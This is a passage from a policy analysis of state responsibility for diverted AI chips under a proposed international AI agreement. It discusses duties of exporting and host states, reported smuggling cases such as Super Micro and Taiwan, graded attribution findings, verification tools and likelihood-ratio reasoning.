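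A duty of effort creates the opposite temptation, to avoid finding out. If the test is what officials knew, a ministry that wants the computing power can escape responsibility by leaving its customs unit short of staff and never asking the electricity company about large new connections. A "should have known" test limits this, but the accuser then has to work out what a diligent ministry would have discovered, and a negligent ministry never made the records that would show it.

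The presumption suits chips best because it puts the burden of proof on the government that controls the records, while letting a deceived government clear itself. It should cover only the failure of controls, so an accuser who alleges that State C bought the chips should have to prove it in the ordinary way. Three additions would make the presumption fairer and harder to evade.

The first is a list of minimum measures. State C could rebut the presumption only if it had licensed chip importers, inspected consignments above a stated size, required electricity suppliers to report large new loads, and audited declared facilities. Taking these measures would not excuse a government that had ignored a specific warning. Poorer countries would need financial help, and time to build the system before the presumption applied to them.

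The agreement should also require states to report losses. The standard nuclear agreement requires a state to file a special report without delay if it believes material may have gone missing or if an international transfer is significantly delayed. The AI draft requires a party to report and halt any prohibited training run it discovers, but Article V has no equivalent for missing chips. State B should have to report within, say, 48 hours of learning that the 256 servers were gone, instead of waiting up to 90 days for the next register.

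Finally, the agreement should add a period for correction. Alvira says a state found in non-compliance must take full corrective action "within a reasonable time". A single deadline would be a mistake for chips, because 2,048 of them could complete a prohibited training run in less than six days. State C should have to switch the machines off within a day and let inspectors confirm it. It could then have 30 days to trace the owners, correct its register and move the chips to a declared facility. State C should get no such allowance for a second hidden cluster with the same owners.

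The duty could also be stricter for larger clusters. A hundred thousand H100s would cost about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price and would be hard for a government to overlook, so an obligation of result would rarely hold a genuinely deceived government responsible. The rebuttable presumption is fairer for clusters of a few thousand chips or fewer, which even Scher and colleagues are unsure anyone could find.

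### What each state along the route should owe

State A, the exporter, controls the licence, the sale and the first set of records, so the agreement can reasonably require outcomes for these. Every export should have a licence and 14 days' notice, and every chip should have a recorded serial number. If a licence is missing, State A has breached its duty, however hard it tried to comply. State A can do much less once the buyer has taken delivery, so its duty should then be one of effort, which means checking the buyer beforehand and stopping further sales after a credible warning. The Arms Trade Treaty only encourages an exporting state to reconsider a licence when new information appears, but an agreement on chips should require it.

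State B, which accepted the chips, should remain accountable for them until another party signs for them or the monitoring body certifies their destruction. Nuclear safeguards use a similar rule for international transfers. The exporting state is responsible until the importing state takes over, so some state is always responsible for the material. Smugglers would not obtain a signature, so State B would still have to account for the 256 servers after they left. It could rebut the presumption by producing its audits, the buyer's false statements and its own prompt report of the loss.

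The agreement should require State D, through which the servers passed, to make a reasonable effort, adjusted to its means, and to meet a few specific duties that are easy to carry out: keeping cargo records, answering the monitoring body's questions by a fixed date, and holding any shipment the body identifies. State D should not be in breach merely because the chips were in its airport overnight.

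The presumption should apply to State C for the undeclared cluster, and State C should also have strict duties to switch the chips off, preserve the records and admit inspectors. A separate article should forbid parties from acquiring or operating undeclared chips, directly or through others. The monitoring body could then find that State B lost control of the servers and that State C failed to detect them, without accusing either government of buying them.

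If the servers had gone to a state outside the agreement, only the parties along the route could have breached it. The draft's main protection is to deny most sales to non-parties. That protection depends on State B, because a smuggler supplying a non-party will look for a buyer in a country that is allowed to have the chips.

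## What do the known AI chip diversions show about governments?

Smugglers already supply China through buyers in countries that are legally allowed to have the chips. No international court has held a government responsible for this trade, and no treaty yet forbids it. Most of the public evidence comes from prosecutors, who only have to prove what particular people did, and from journalists, who can't compel anyone to answer.

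### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server builder: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker whom the prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and the manager told executives of an unnamed company in Southeast Asia what to order. The company posed as the end user, and a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for China.

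The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, but prosecutors don't say that all of them went to China. The most definite figure they give is at least $510 million worth sent there between late April and mid-May 2025. At the price used for the 2,048 chips, $510 million would buy about 16,000 H100s, eight times as many as in the example cluster. The real number is probably lower, because a server costs more than its chips.

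The smugglers also allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, and later reused some for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

A local regulator who visited that warehouse might have counted the boxes, checked the serial numbers and left satisfied. In the chip example, State B could have made a real effort and still been deceived in the same way. The minimum measures in an AI agreement should therefore require inspectors to switch on a sample of machines.

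In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, and his trial has moved to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Sun's plea establishes his own part in the scheme but does not prove that Super Micro's senior staff ran it, which Liaw's trial will have to decide. Prosecutors have not charged the company, and they describe its compliance team as a target of the deception.

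The Justice Department does not accuse any government or name the customers in China. It didn't need to, because shipping these servers to China without a licence is an offence whoever receives them. The absence of a named state buyer is therefore weak evidence that there wasn't one. Investigators probably know more than they have published, because the defendants discussed in encrypted messages where in China the servers were to go. A monitoring body with those addresses could ask who occupied the buildings and who paid for the servers.

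### State buyers in China

The best evidence of state buyers comes from Chinese purchasing records. In 2024, Reuters examined tenders in which 11 little-known Chinese retailers sold restricted Nvidia chips. The South China Morning Post reported that the buyers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state-run aviation research centre, a space science centre, two universities, an earthquake administration and an investment firm owned by a provincial government.

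C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents for a New York Times investigation. It found that some buyers were already on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, for supporting China's military modernisation. The newspaper counted more than a dozen state organisations, some with military ties, that had bought banned chips. According to The Decoder, the chips were used in research on nuclear weapons, torpedoes and stealth fighters.

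A purchase by the Academy of Sciences or the earthquake administration is very probably an act of China, because both are state bodies. The investment firm is a harder case because a province merely owns it.

But buying a chip from a retailer in China is different from smuggling it into the country. A laboratory might not have known or asked how the retailer got it. Some of the chips might have entered China lawfully. Reuters could not tell whether the retailers were selling stock from before the United States tightened its rules, and Nvidia said the tenders specified products that had been widely available until then. The South China Morning Post noted that the trade was not illegal in mainland China.

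Under an AI agreement, an accuser might not have to find out who smuggled the chips. If China had promised not to acquire undeclared chips, a state laboratory's purchase of them would be a breach.

The tenders were public, which suggests that these institutes were not buying through a covert state programme. Secret military purchases would not appear in public tenders, so the tenders cannot show whether those purchases exist or how large they are.

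The private market was also large enough to fill an order like the one in the example. One trader showed New York Times reporters evidence that a single shipment from Hong Kong to the mainland had carried more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, worth $103 million. Other traders said customers often ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A ministry could have bought from these traders without setting up its own network, and its order would have looked much like anyone else's.

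### Chinese officials who tried to keep the chips out

China's government has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips, because it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that customs officers at major ports had begun strict checks on semiconductor shipments. They looked first for the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and later for smuggled chips too.

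The policy has since affected chips that the United States was willing to sell. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), Nvidia told the New York Times in November 2026 that China strictly limits H200 imports, and Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Later that month, Bloomberg published *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

These restrictions count against the theory that China's government as a whole is directing the smuggling. If it wanted as many Nvidia chips as possible, it probably wouldn't leave 600,000 of them in Hong Kong. Nvidia's spokesman argued more broadly that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology". Such dependence is a reason for the military to avoid the chips, but the purchasing records suggest that some military-linked buyers wanted them anyway. Nvidia also has a commercial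 interest in playing down military use.

The restrictions would weaken China's position in a dispute about due diligence. A government that can hold back 600,000 licensed chips clearly has a working customs service, so it would struggle to argue that it could not check imports. The parallel with Albania's close watch over the Corfu Channel is limited, though, because smugglers hide their chips from customs, whereas licensed imports are declared.

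Chinese agencies can also work against one another. A customs service may seize smuggled chips at the port in the same month that a state laboratory buys some from a retailer. The seizures would not offset a breach by the laboratory.

### What Taiwan did

On 24 August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that eight face charges of breach of trust and forgery, and the ninth faces charges over money taken from a distributor. The group allegedly produced documents stating that all 130 servers would stay in Taiwan.

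ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) gives the prosecutors' account of the routes, which brings in several other governments:

| Route | Servers | Authorities that might have stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Indonesia to mainland China | 50 | Taiwan, Indonesia, China |
| Taiwan directly to mainland China | 16 | Taiwan, China |
| Taiwan to Japan to Hong Kong to mainland China | 8 | Taiwan, Japan, China |
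| Declared for Japan but never left Taiwan | 56 | Taiwan, which did stop them |

The quantities are small but would matter under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. According to Nvidia's published figures, a standard server with eight B300s has the computing power of about 18 H100s. One such server would exceed the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and the 74 servers that reached China would total about 1,350.

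The smugglers' claim about the servers' location should have been easy to disprove. 王 (2026), in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*, reported that the data centre they named lacked the power and bandwidth to run 130 of the servers. At roughly 14 kilowatts each, the servers would have needed about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. Nvidia's rules required a site visit for an order of this size, but prosecutors say that the Nvidia manager emailed his superiors that the check was complete. A government that relied on the company's checks would have been deceived too. An electricity company could have exposed the lie by comparing the site's power supply with what the servers would need.

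Taiwan did well once it had warning. The American indictment in March accused a manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office. *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026) described the Taiwanese case as an independent investigation that followed that indictment, and credited customs officers with noticing irregularities in the 56 servers. By late July, after three rounds of searches, seven suspects were in custody, according to TechNews 科技新報's *內鬼抓到了！涉嫌走私輝達高階 AI 晶片至中國，輝達經理羈押禁見* (2026). Taiwan's indictment came about five months after the American one.

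This is strong evidence that Taiwan's government was not sponsoring the trade, though it would still have to explain how 16 servers went directly to China. The charges also suggest that its laws may not cover all such smuggling. Prosecutors relied on breach of trust and forgery, and are seeking the maximum of five years in prison for four defendants. Those charges might not have been available if smugglers had paid for the servers honestly and forged no papers. An agreement that required each party to make the smuggling itself a crime would remove that doubt.

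The prosecutors also allege that the money for the servers came from a Chinese company and that the Nvidia manager concealed this. The source of the money helps identify a sponsor more than the serial numbers could. But finding out who backed the company would probably require Chinese bank and company records that Taiwan cannot demand.

Taiwan's status would complicate any agreement led by the United States and China. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips, but China regards the island as part of its territory and would resist accepting it as a party. The drafters would have to decide who is responsible for Taiwan's exports, because China could hardly be held responsible for a customs service it doesn't control.

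### What Singapore and Malaysia did

Singapore prosecuted early but could say little about where the servers went. In February 2025, it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. The following week, the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. Because the investigation was continuing, he did not link the case to any Chinese buyer (Fortune, 2025).

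Like Taiwan, Singapore treated the suppliers as the victims of a lie. The charges show that Singapore was willing to act against people who used its companies as cover, but not whether its officials should have noticed the trade sooner. The minister's caution also illustrates a problem for a monitoring body, because a government investigating properly may have good reasons to withhold an answer.

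In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began to require a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of American high-performance AI chips, with 30 days' notice. By then Malaysia had reason to know about the smuggling. Singapore had said publicly that suspect servers had gone to Malaysia, and smugglers had used the country before. In a Florida case, a sham company sent 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand, according to TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown*.

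Malaysia can point to the permit rule if an accuser says it had no controls at all, but the rule counts for less if officials don't enforce it. A monitoring body would want to know how many permits officials had refused, which shipments they had opened, and whether they had prosecuted anyone for failing to apply for one.

Prosecutors have not named the country where the company in the Super Micro case is based, so we can't learn anything about that country from these responses. Its government may have received a confidential warning or learned of the scheme from the news. An outsider can't judge its response without knowing the date and content of any warning.

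### Licences for doubtful buyers

The clearest documents showing a government's approval come from the United States, the exporting state. On 8 December 2025, President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, and the Justice Department announced a smuggling crackdown, Operation Gatekeeper, the same day (The Wire China, 2026). The Commerce Department then approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to records that a House committee released on 19 November (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026).

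According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the records cover December 2025 to May 2026 and their entries read "Approved, not shipped". They do not show how many of the chips arrived. The committee said that four approved buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, were on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some recipients to that list only after the Commerce Department had approved their licences.

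New Matrix was a more doubtful choice. The New York Times reported on 7 November that the Commerce Department had approved the 17-month-old company to assemble H200s into servers. Its listed address in Beijing was an empty space with wires hanging from the ceiling, and the property managers had no record of the company. Times of AI reports that two of New Matrix's main owners also appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front. In September, the New York Times had found an office at Maginfra, another approved company, that appeared to be unused.

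These are a newspaper's findings, and no authority has ruled that either company is a front. An empty office doesn't prove that anyone diverted chips, either. But by visiting the building, a reporter learned what a licensing officer would need to know before approving a sale. If an agreement required State A to check buyers before approving sales, an approval like this one would be hard to defend.

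The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says it reviews every application for national security risks. It reported $324 million in penalties in 2025 and more than 90 new enforcement officers in 2026. For comparison, the alleged Super Micro scheme moved $510 million worth of servers in about three weeks. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in 2025 that the bureau had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. The bureau's officers need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a buyer in China.

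Limited staff may be only part of the explanation. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the bureau's head had pressed staff to speed up the H200 approvals. A tribunal would probably excuse a shortage of inspectors more readily than an instruction to approve exports faster.

Licences also weaken the evidence from a trace. Fortune (2026) reported that, in a separate case, the American government is seeking forfeiture of 50 H200s that it says smugglers tried to divert. An H200 found in a Beijing data centre could now be a smuggled chip, a licensed chip where it is allowed to be, or a licensed chip that the approved buyer has passed on. Inspectors would need to see the licence and its conditions to tell which.

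### Chinese-owned companies in California

Some chips may reach Chinese companies without a licence or smuggling. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Chinese-owned American customers, RiCloud AI and Aivres. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) reports that both are Nvidia partners and that some chips were later leased or sold to companies in Southeast Asia. The American government has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

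*CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Nvidia classes its sales to RiCloud as domestic in its public filings, and that RiCloud's chief executive graduated from a Chinese military university. His education might justify a closer look at RiCloud, but it does not show that he acts for the Chinese military.

A Chinese company can also use chips without bringing them across the border, by renting computing power from a data centre in Southeast Asia. American law does not require a licence for that. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to change this, but the Senate had not yet approved it when Asia Times described the dispute over Aivres.

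An AI agreement that tracked only the location of chips would also miss this arrangement. State B's register could list the correct hall for every chip while State C's defence ministry rented the whole cluster through a private company. To detect this, inspectors would have to examine the customers' contracts and the work the chips were doing.

### How many chips, and for whom?

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand entered China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a repost of a New York Times article, cites experts who put the total at "perhaps hundreds of thousands".

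Counting chips without their types adds further uncertainty. By Nvidia's figures, an A100 is about a third as fast as an H100 and a B300 is more than twice as fast, so 100,000 smuggled chips could be equivalent to roughly 32,000 to 227,000 H100s. Estimates can also cover different periods. Rented chips in Southeast Asia do not belong in the total, because they never entered China.

Even an accurate count of smuggled chips would not show that a government was behind the smuggling, because private demand is large enough to explain it. Companies applied to send China 3.4 million chips legally, about 24 times the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. Smuggling is also profitable enough to attract people without government encouragement. In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors put the illegal gains at $21.2 million on 74 servers, or about $287,000 per server.

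A large total is better evidence that officials should have noticed something, but it can mislead here too. Suppose smugglers moved 300,000 chips into China in a year, eight to a server. The 37,500 servers would weigh about 4,900 tonnes, roughly a thousandth of the cargo that Hong Kong's airport handles annually. Customs officers could easily have missed them if they were not looking for them. Once the port checks began in 2025, China would find it harder to claim that its officers were not looking.

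## Which findings would justify naming a government rather than a criminal network?

If a monitoring body finds the 2,048 chips in State C, it will nearly always be able to name a criminal network, because somebody lied to buy the servers and then moved them across a border. It may also be able to name a government, since smugglers can work for a ministry, and officials can protect a trade they did not start or neglect to stop it. The body's findings about the government depend on what it can prove about officials, and it should settle the wording for each level of proof before it has a suspect.

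### Four grades of finding

The scheme below, which no agreement has adopted, combines the law on state responsibility, the practice of UN panels and research on verification.

| Grade | Facts required | Innocent explanation to exclude | Strongest wording justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips unaccounted for | Authentic serial numbers, and no record of a lawful transfer or certified destruction | A late register update, a clerical error, chips away for repair, copied serial numbers | "State B has not accounted for 2,048 chips" |
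| Failure to prevent | The state had a duty and the means to meet it, but left out a check that would probably have exposed the scheme | Officials made a competent check and skilled forgers beat it | "State C did not take the measures that the agreement requires" |
| Knowing toleration | Officials with the power to act knew about this cluster and let it run | The warning never reached them, a bribed subordinate hid the site, or police were watching it to catch the organisers | "State C knew of the cluster and allowed it to operate" |
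| State direction or use | A state body ordered, bought, ran or used the cluster, or instructed the people who did | An official acted privately, a state body rented computing time without knowing that the cluster was undeclared, or somebody planted the evidence | "State C's defence institute operated the undeclared cluster" |

The grades describe a government's conduct, so investigators also need to state how confident they are in each finding. They might be certain that State C failed to prevent the smuggling but only fairly confident that its officials knew about it. Two states can also receive different grades in the same case. State B may only have chips unaccounted for, while State C knowingly tolerated the cluster where those chips ended up.

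When investigators report that a government directed the smuggling or used the chips, their wording has to match what they proved. If a state laboratory bought smuggled chips from a retailer and runs them in a cluster, investigators could accurately say that it "operated" the cluster, but not that it "smuggled" the chips.

### What the verification tools can prove

Most proposed verification tools would help to locate chips, but a chip's location is seldom enough to support more than the lowest grade. Avellar and Grunewald rated ten tools by how reliably each would expose a violation by state-linked buyers, specialist brokers, or companies hiding behind shell firms. A high rating means all three would find the tool difficult to evade. The ratings are the researchers' judgement rather than trial results, and they don't measure how well a tool would reveal who ordered a diversion.

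Custody records can matter for attribution, even though the two researchers rate them low, because a customs director's genuine signature on a false form links an official to the shipment.

On-site inspection gets a high rating, though the Super Micro indictment shows how smugglers might defeat it. Avellar and Grunewald note that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. They advise inspectors to get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance and check them on arrival. Inspectors should also record who escorted them, because an official who vouched for a hall of dummy servers would later be a witness and perhaps a suspect.

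Random return requests also get a high rating. An authority picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner a day or two to deliver those chips to a nearby office. If State B's buyer had sent away only a tenth of its 2,048 chips, a request for 30 chips would include at least one missing chip about 96 per cent of the time. The buyer might put a missing chip's serial number on another chip, so the staff who receive the chips must be able to recognise a swap.

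Location checks by signal delay, also rated high, could supply a date, which a trace lacks. If the 2,048 chips stop responding from State B on 3 March and an official certifies on 20 March that they are all present, investigators can question him about that specific statement. Nvidia's version will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that current chips could protect their secret keys from the most capable governments. Anyone who extracted a key could make another chip respond in place of the original.

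A challenge inspection would let investigators see inside the hidden site. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the state must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call. Until then, other parties may watch the site and inspect the people and vehicles leaving it. The operators could hardly remove 33 tonnes of servers unnoticed, but they could take only minutes to erase the records of who had used them. The arrangement therefore protects evidence that chips were diverted much better than evidence of who directed the operation. To establish who directed it, investigators may need the customers' own computers, bank files and staff.

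Witnesses are the most promising source of evidence about who gave the orders, but also the hardest to assess. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. The paper counts 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret site with 2,048 chips would need far fewer people, and its owners could vet them. But the possible witnesses include finance, procurement and legal staff as well as engineers, and a procurement clerk may know which ministry approved an order.

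The draft by Scher and colleagues would protect public officials, suppliers and relatives who come forward, cancel any secrecy clauses in their contracts and offer them asylum. Asylum may be necessary to get testimony against a government, but it also gives people a motive to exaggerate. Investigators should look for details in each account that they can check, such as an invoice number or the layout of a room.

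National intelligence services may learn of a site before the monitoring body does. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often heard of violations from national agencies. Other governments can't easily check their intelligence, so the monitoring body should treat it as a reason to investigate and base its finding on evidence it has obtained itself.

### Who used the chips, and who paid

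The next table lists the most likely source of each kind of evidence, how reliable that source is, and the most serious grade the evidence could support with little corroboration.

| Evidence | Likeliest source | Reliability of the source | Most serious grade supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the chips | Challenge inspection, audit of computing time | High for the machines, medium for usage records | Direction or use |
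| Who paid | Financial audit, whistleblowers | Unclear | Direction or use, if the money was for these chips |
| Site and grid permits | Public files, interviews | Good if the files are complete | Failure to prevent |
| Customs records | Custody records | Low | Failure to prevent |
| False register entries | On-site inspection, return requests, signal delay | High that the entry is false, low on who knew | Failure to prevent, or more if officials knew |
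| Repeated shipments | Custody records, signal delay | Mixed | Failure to prevent |
| Blocked inspection | The monitoring body's own log | High | Breach of the duty to admit inspectors |
| Response to notice | Dated letters and receipts | High | Knowing toleration |

The strongest evidence is that a government body used the chips, because this is hard to explain away. If a defence institute's staff log in to the machines every day and its models are on the disks, investigators don't have to reconstruct a chain of brokers, but they still have to measure how much of the cluster the institute used. In 30 days, 2,048 chips provide about 1.47 million chip-hours. An institute that used 40,000 chip-hours, or 3 per cent, might have rented time through a reseller and never asked where the machines were, while one that used 1.4 million was effectively the only customer.

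Avellar and Grunewald describe a useful audit in which a computing provider adds up the work it did for each customer and checks the sum against the total hours billed. They give it a medium rating, and the operator of a hidden site would probably falsify its books. Metered electricity use provides a rough check on those books. If the machines ran at full load all month but the books cover only 300,000 chip-hours, about 80 per cent of the work has no named customer.

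Payment is nearly as good as evidence if investigators can connect it to the order. If a defence ministry transferred $64 million to the broker a week before delivery, with the order number on the transfer, that would be close to proof that the ministry bought the chips. A commercial loan from a state-owned bank is much weaker evidence, because such banks lend to thousands of private firms. Ownership is weaker still. The two Californian chip buyers that CBS News identified have Chinese owners, which is a reason to ask who controls the purchases but doesn't show that a government ordered any.

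Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement because companies can forge accounts, though forgery is harder when employees can report it. A monitoring body would also want the records of the bank that received the money, because a forger in State C can alter one side of a transfer much more easily than both.

### Permits, customs files and the register

Permits matter for this cluster because it is too small for other methods to find reliably. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, well above this cluster's 2,048 chips. A classifier described in the survey found every data centre in its sample above that size and none below it. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that data centres of roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents use the same kind of rooftop chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

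An official who approved the power connection may therefore have believed that the building was a cold store, which also draws a steady load day and night. What the applicant told the official matters more than the size of the load. If the applicant wrote "cold store" on the form, that helps State C by showing that somebody deceived the agency. If the applicant wrote "AI data centre", then one public office had written notice of a site that another office left out of the register. That supports a finding of failure to prevent, because comparing the two offices' records would have exposed the cluster. It does not prove toleration unless somebody compared them and kept quiet.

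Customs records have a similar limit, because cargo can clear under a false description whether officers were careless, corrupt or deceived. An instruction from a ministry to release 33 tonnes of cargo unopened would be much stronger evidence of government involvement, particularly if the ministry had never shown interest in that importer before. Investigators should look for departures from routine, so they also need the files on ordinary shipments.

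A false register is the state's own failure, but the finding is more serious if officials knew it was false. Suppose an editing record shows that State C's ministry listed the data centre in January and deleted it in February, after a call from the defence institute. The deletion would be evidence that officials knew the register was false, and the call would be a lead for investigating whether the state directed the smuggling. If the private operator had never reported the site, its absence from the register would show only that State C's controls had missed it.

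### Repeated shipments, refusals and replies

Ten consignments through one airport are harder for officials to overlook than one, but all ten may have relied on a single forged licence that nobody re-examined, so the same deception may have worked each time. Shipments that continue after a warning are stronger evidence against the government, because the warning gives officials a reason to check the licence.

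A refusal to admit inspectors is easy to prove but hard to interpret, because military sites contain many secrets besides AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest handling ambiguous cases in steps, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of computing clusters and partial penalties. These steps help investigators test a claim of secrecy. For example, State C could let an outside team confirm at the substation that the building's power is off, without any inspector entering the building. If it refuses that too, secrecy is a much less convincing explanation.

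Investigators also have to be sure that State C was the one refusing the inspection. A veto in the Executive Council is not evidence against State C. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must also accept the inspectors. If State C rejects every inspector on the approved list, that counts as evidence against it.

A government's response to being notified of a violation gives investigators the most information for the least effort. Baker and colleagues propose using reports as a guide to attribution. A host government should normally discover a violation on its territory before an international body does, so reporting it shifts suspicion to the operator, while staying silent raises suspicion of the government. For a cluster that satellites can't reliably detect, silence is weaker evidence than a report, because State C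 may not know about the cluster until somebody tells it.

The same test applies to exporting states. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported insiders' allegations that the heads of the US Commerce Department had obstructed smuggling investigations. It also reported that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI. If an agreement were in force and the allegations were true, the obstruction would count against the United States, but the investigators' approach to the FBI would show that part of its government was trying to act.

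### Three endings for the 2,048 chips

Suppose the monitoring body sends State C the address of the data centre on a Monday, and State C's police raid it on Thursday. They arrest the operators, keep the machines and logs intact, and hand over the bank records. The speed of the raid is good evidence against toleration. But if State C never licensed the importer as the agreement required, the raid does not excuse that failure to prevent. If State C did make the required checks, the body should report that a private network ran an undeclared cluster and that State C closed it three days after notice. State B would still have to explain how the servers left its declared buyer.

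The body should check whether the raid was genuine, because a government that was running the site might give up part of it and blame a few technicians. If the police produce only 1,600 chips, the case should stay open, since the missing 448 are 28 times the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. Inspectors should also ask to interview the arrested people without State C's officials in the room.

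In a second ending, State C ignores three notices over 30 days, and a public agency is found to have approved the site's power supply. State C has missed both of the draft's deadlines for replying, so its silence is itself a breach. In those 30 days, the cluster could have completed five training runs at the prohibited level. State C's failure to prevent is clear from the time it could have acted on the first notice.

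A finding of knowing toleration needs a little more evidence. The body should confirm that each notice gave the address, that it reached an office with the power to act, and that State C was not secretly watching the site to catch the organisers. State C could show an inspector a police file in confidence to prove that it was. If it offers nothing, the body can say that State C knew of a specific report about the cluster and allowed the site to keep running. The power approval is further evidence of what State C knew if the application mentioned AI servers. Nothing in this ending shows that State C ordered or used the chips, and the body should state this in its finding because other governments will be tempted to assume that it did.

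In the last ending, inspectors find that a defence institute runs the site. Its engineers hold the administrator accounts, its projects take up the machines' capacity, and officials have listed the building in the register as a warehouse. Because the institute is a state body, the finding should be that State C operated an undeclared cluster and submitted a false register. That finding does not require knowing which smuggler delivered the servers.

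Even then, the evidence does not prove that State C organised the smuggling or that its leaders knew about the cluster. The institute may have bought the machines from a dealer who had already smuggled them in, and it may have deceived the cabinet as well as the inspectors. Neither possibility would clear State C of operating the cluster. But the claim that "State C's leaders organised the smuggling" would go beyond the evidence, and if it proved wrong, State C could use the error to discredit the rest of the report.

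### Combining several weaker items

Investigators will seldom find evidence as conclusive as the institute's accounts. More often they will have a few suggestive items, which they can combine using likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the government directed the smuggling than if it did not. Investigators multiply the starting odds that the government directed the smuggling by the ratio for each independent item to get the new odds.

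Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds of state direction start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. Investigators then assign likelihood ratios to three findings: a state-owned bank lent the buyer the money on unusually generous terms (3), a foreign intelligence service reports that military officers visit the site (2), and a former technician says that those officers decided what the machines worked on (5).

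(1 ÷ 4) × 3 × 2 × 5 = 7.5

Odds of 7.5 to 1 are a probability of about 88 per cent. If the intelligence service got its information from the same technician, its report adds nothing, and the odds fall to 3.75 to 1, or about 79 per cent. In the earlier invented comparison of responses, bombing the data centre made sense only above 80 per cent, so counting the technician's evidence twice would have been enough to make an attack look justified.

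The calculation also has to include evidence in State C's favour. If State C opened the site within a day, and an innocent government was three times as likely to do that as a guilty one, the odds of guilt fall from 7.5 to 2.5 and the probability from 88 to 71 per cent.

The calculation can also show why a less serious finding is sometimes safe when a graver one is not. Take three explanations for the cluster and suppose that State C then ignores three notices:

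| Explanation | Probability before | Chance that such a government ignores three notices | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private smuggling that officials had not noticed | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Knowing toleration | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| State direction or use | 20% | 60% | 40% |

The silence doubles the probability that the state directed the smuggling, but only to 40 per cent. The probability that officials at least knew about the cluster rises from 40 to 80 per cent, because a government would know about it whether it directed the smuggling or tolerated it. Further silence would not help investigators tell direction from tolerance. They would need other evidence, such as who used the machines.

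These numbers are best used to catch mistakes. To choose a ratio, an analyst has to ask how often the same evidence would appear if the government were innocent, a question people tend to forget once they have a suspect. Two teams can set their ratios separately and then discuss the largest differences. Setting ratios also makes it obvious when two items share a source.

The final percentage is much less reliable. If each of the three ratios in the first example were half as large, the result would be 48 per cent instead of 88. With the original ratios and starting odds of 1 to 20, it would be 60 per cent. Nobody has a record of past AI agreements from which to estimate any of these figures.

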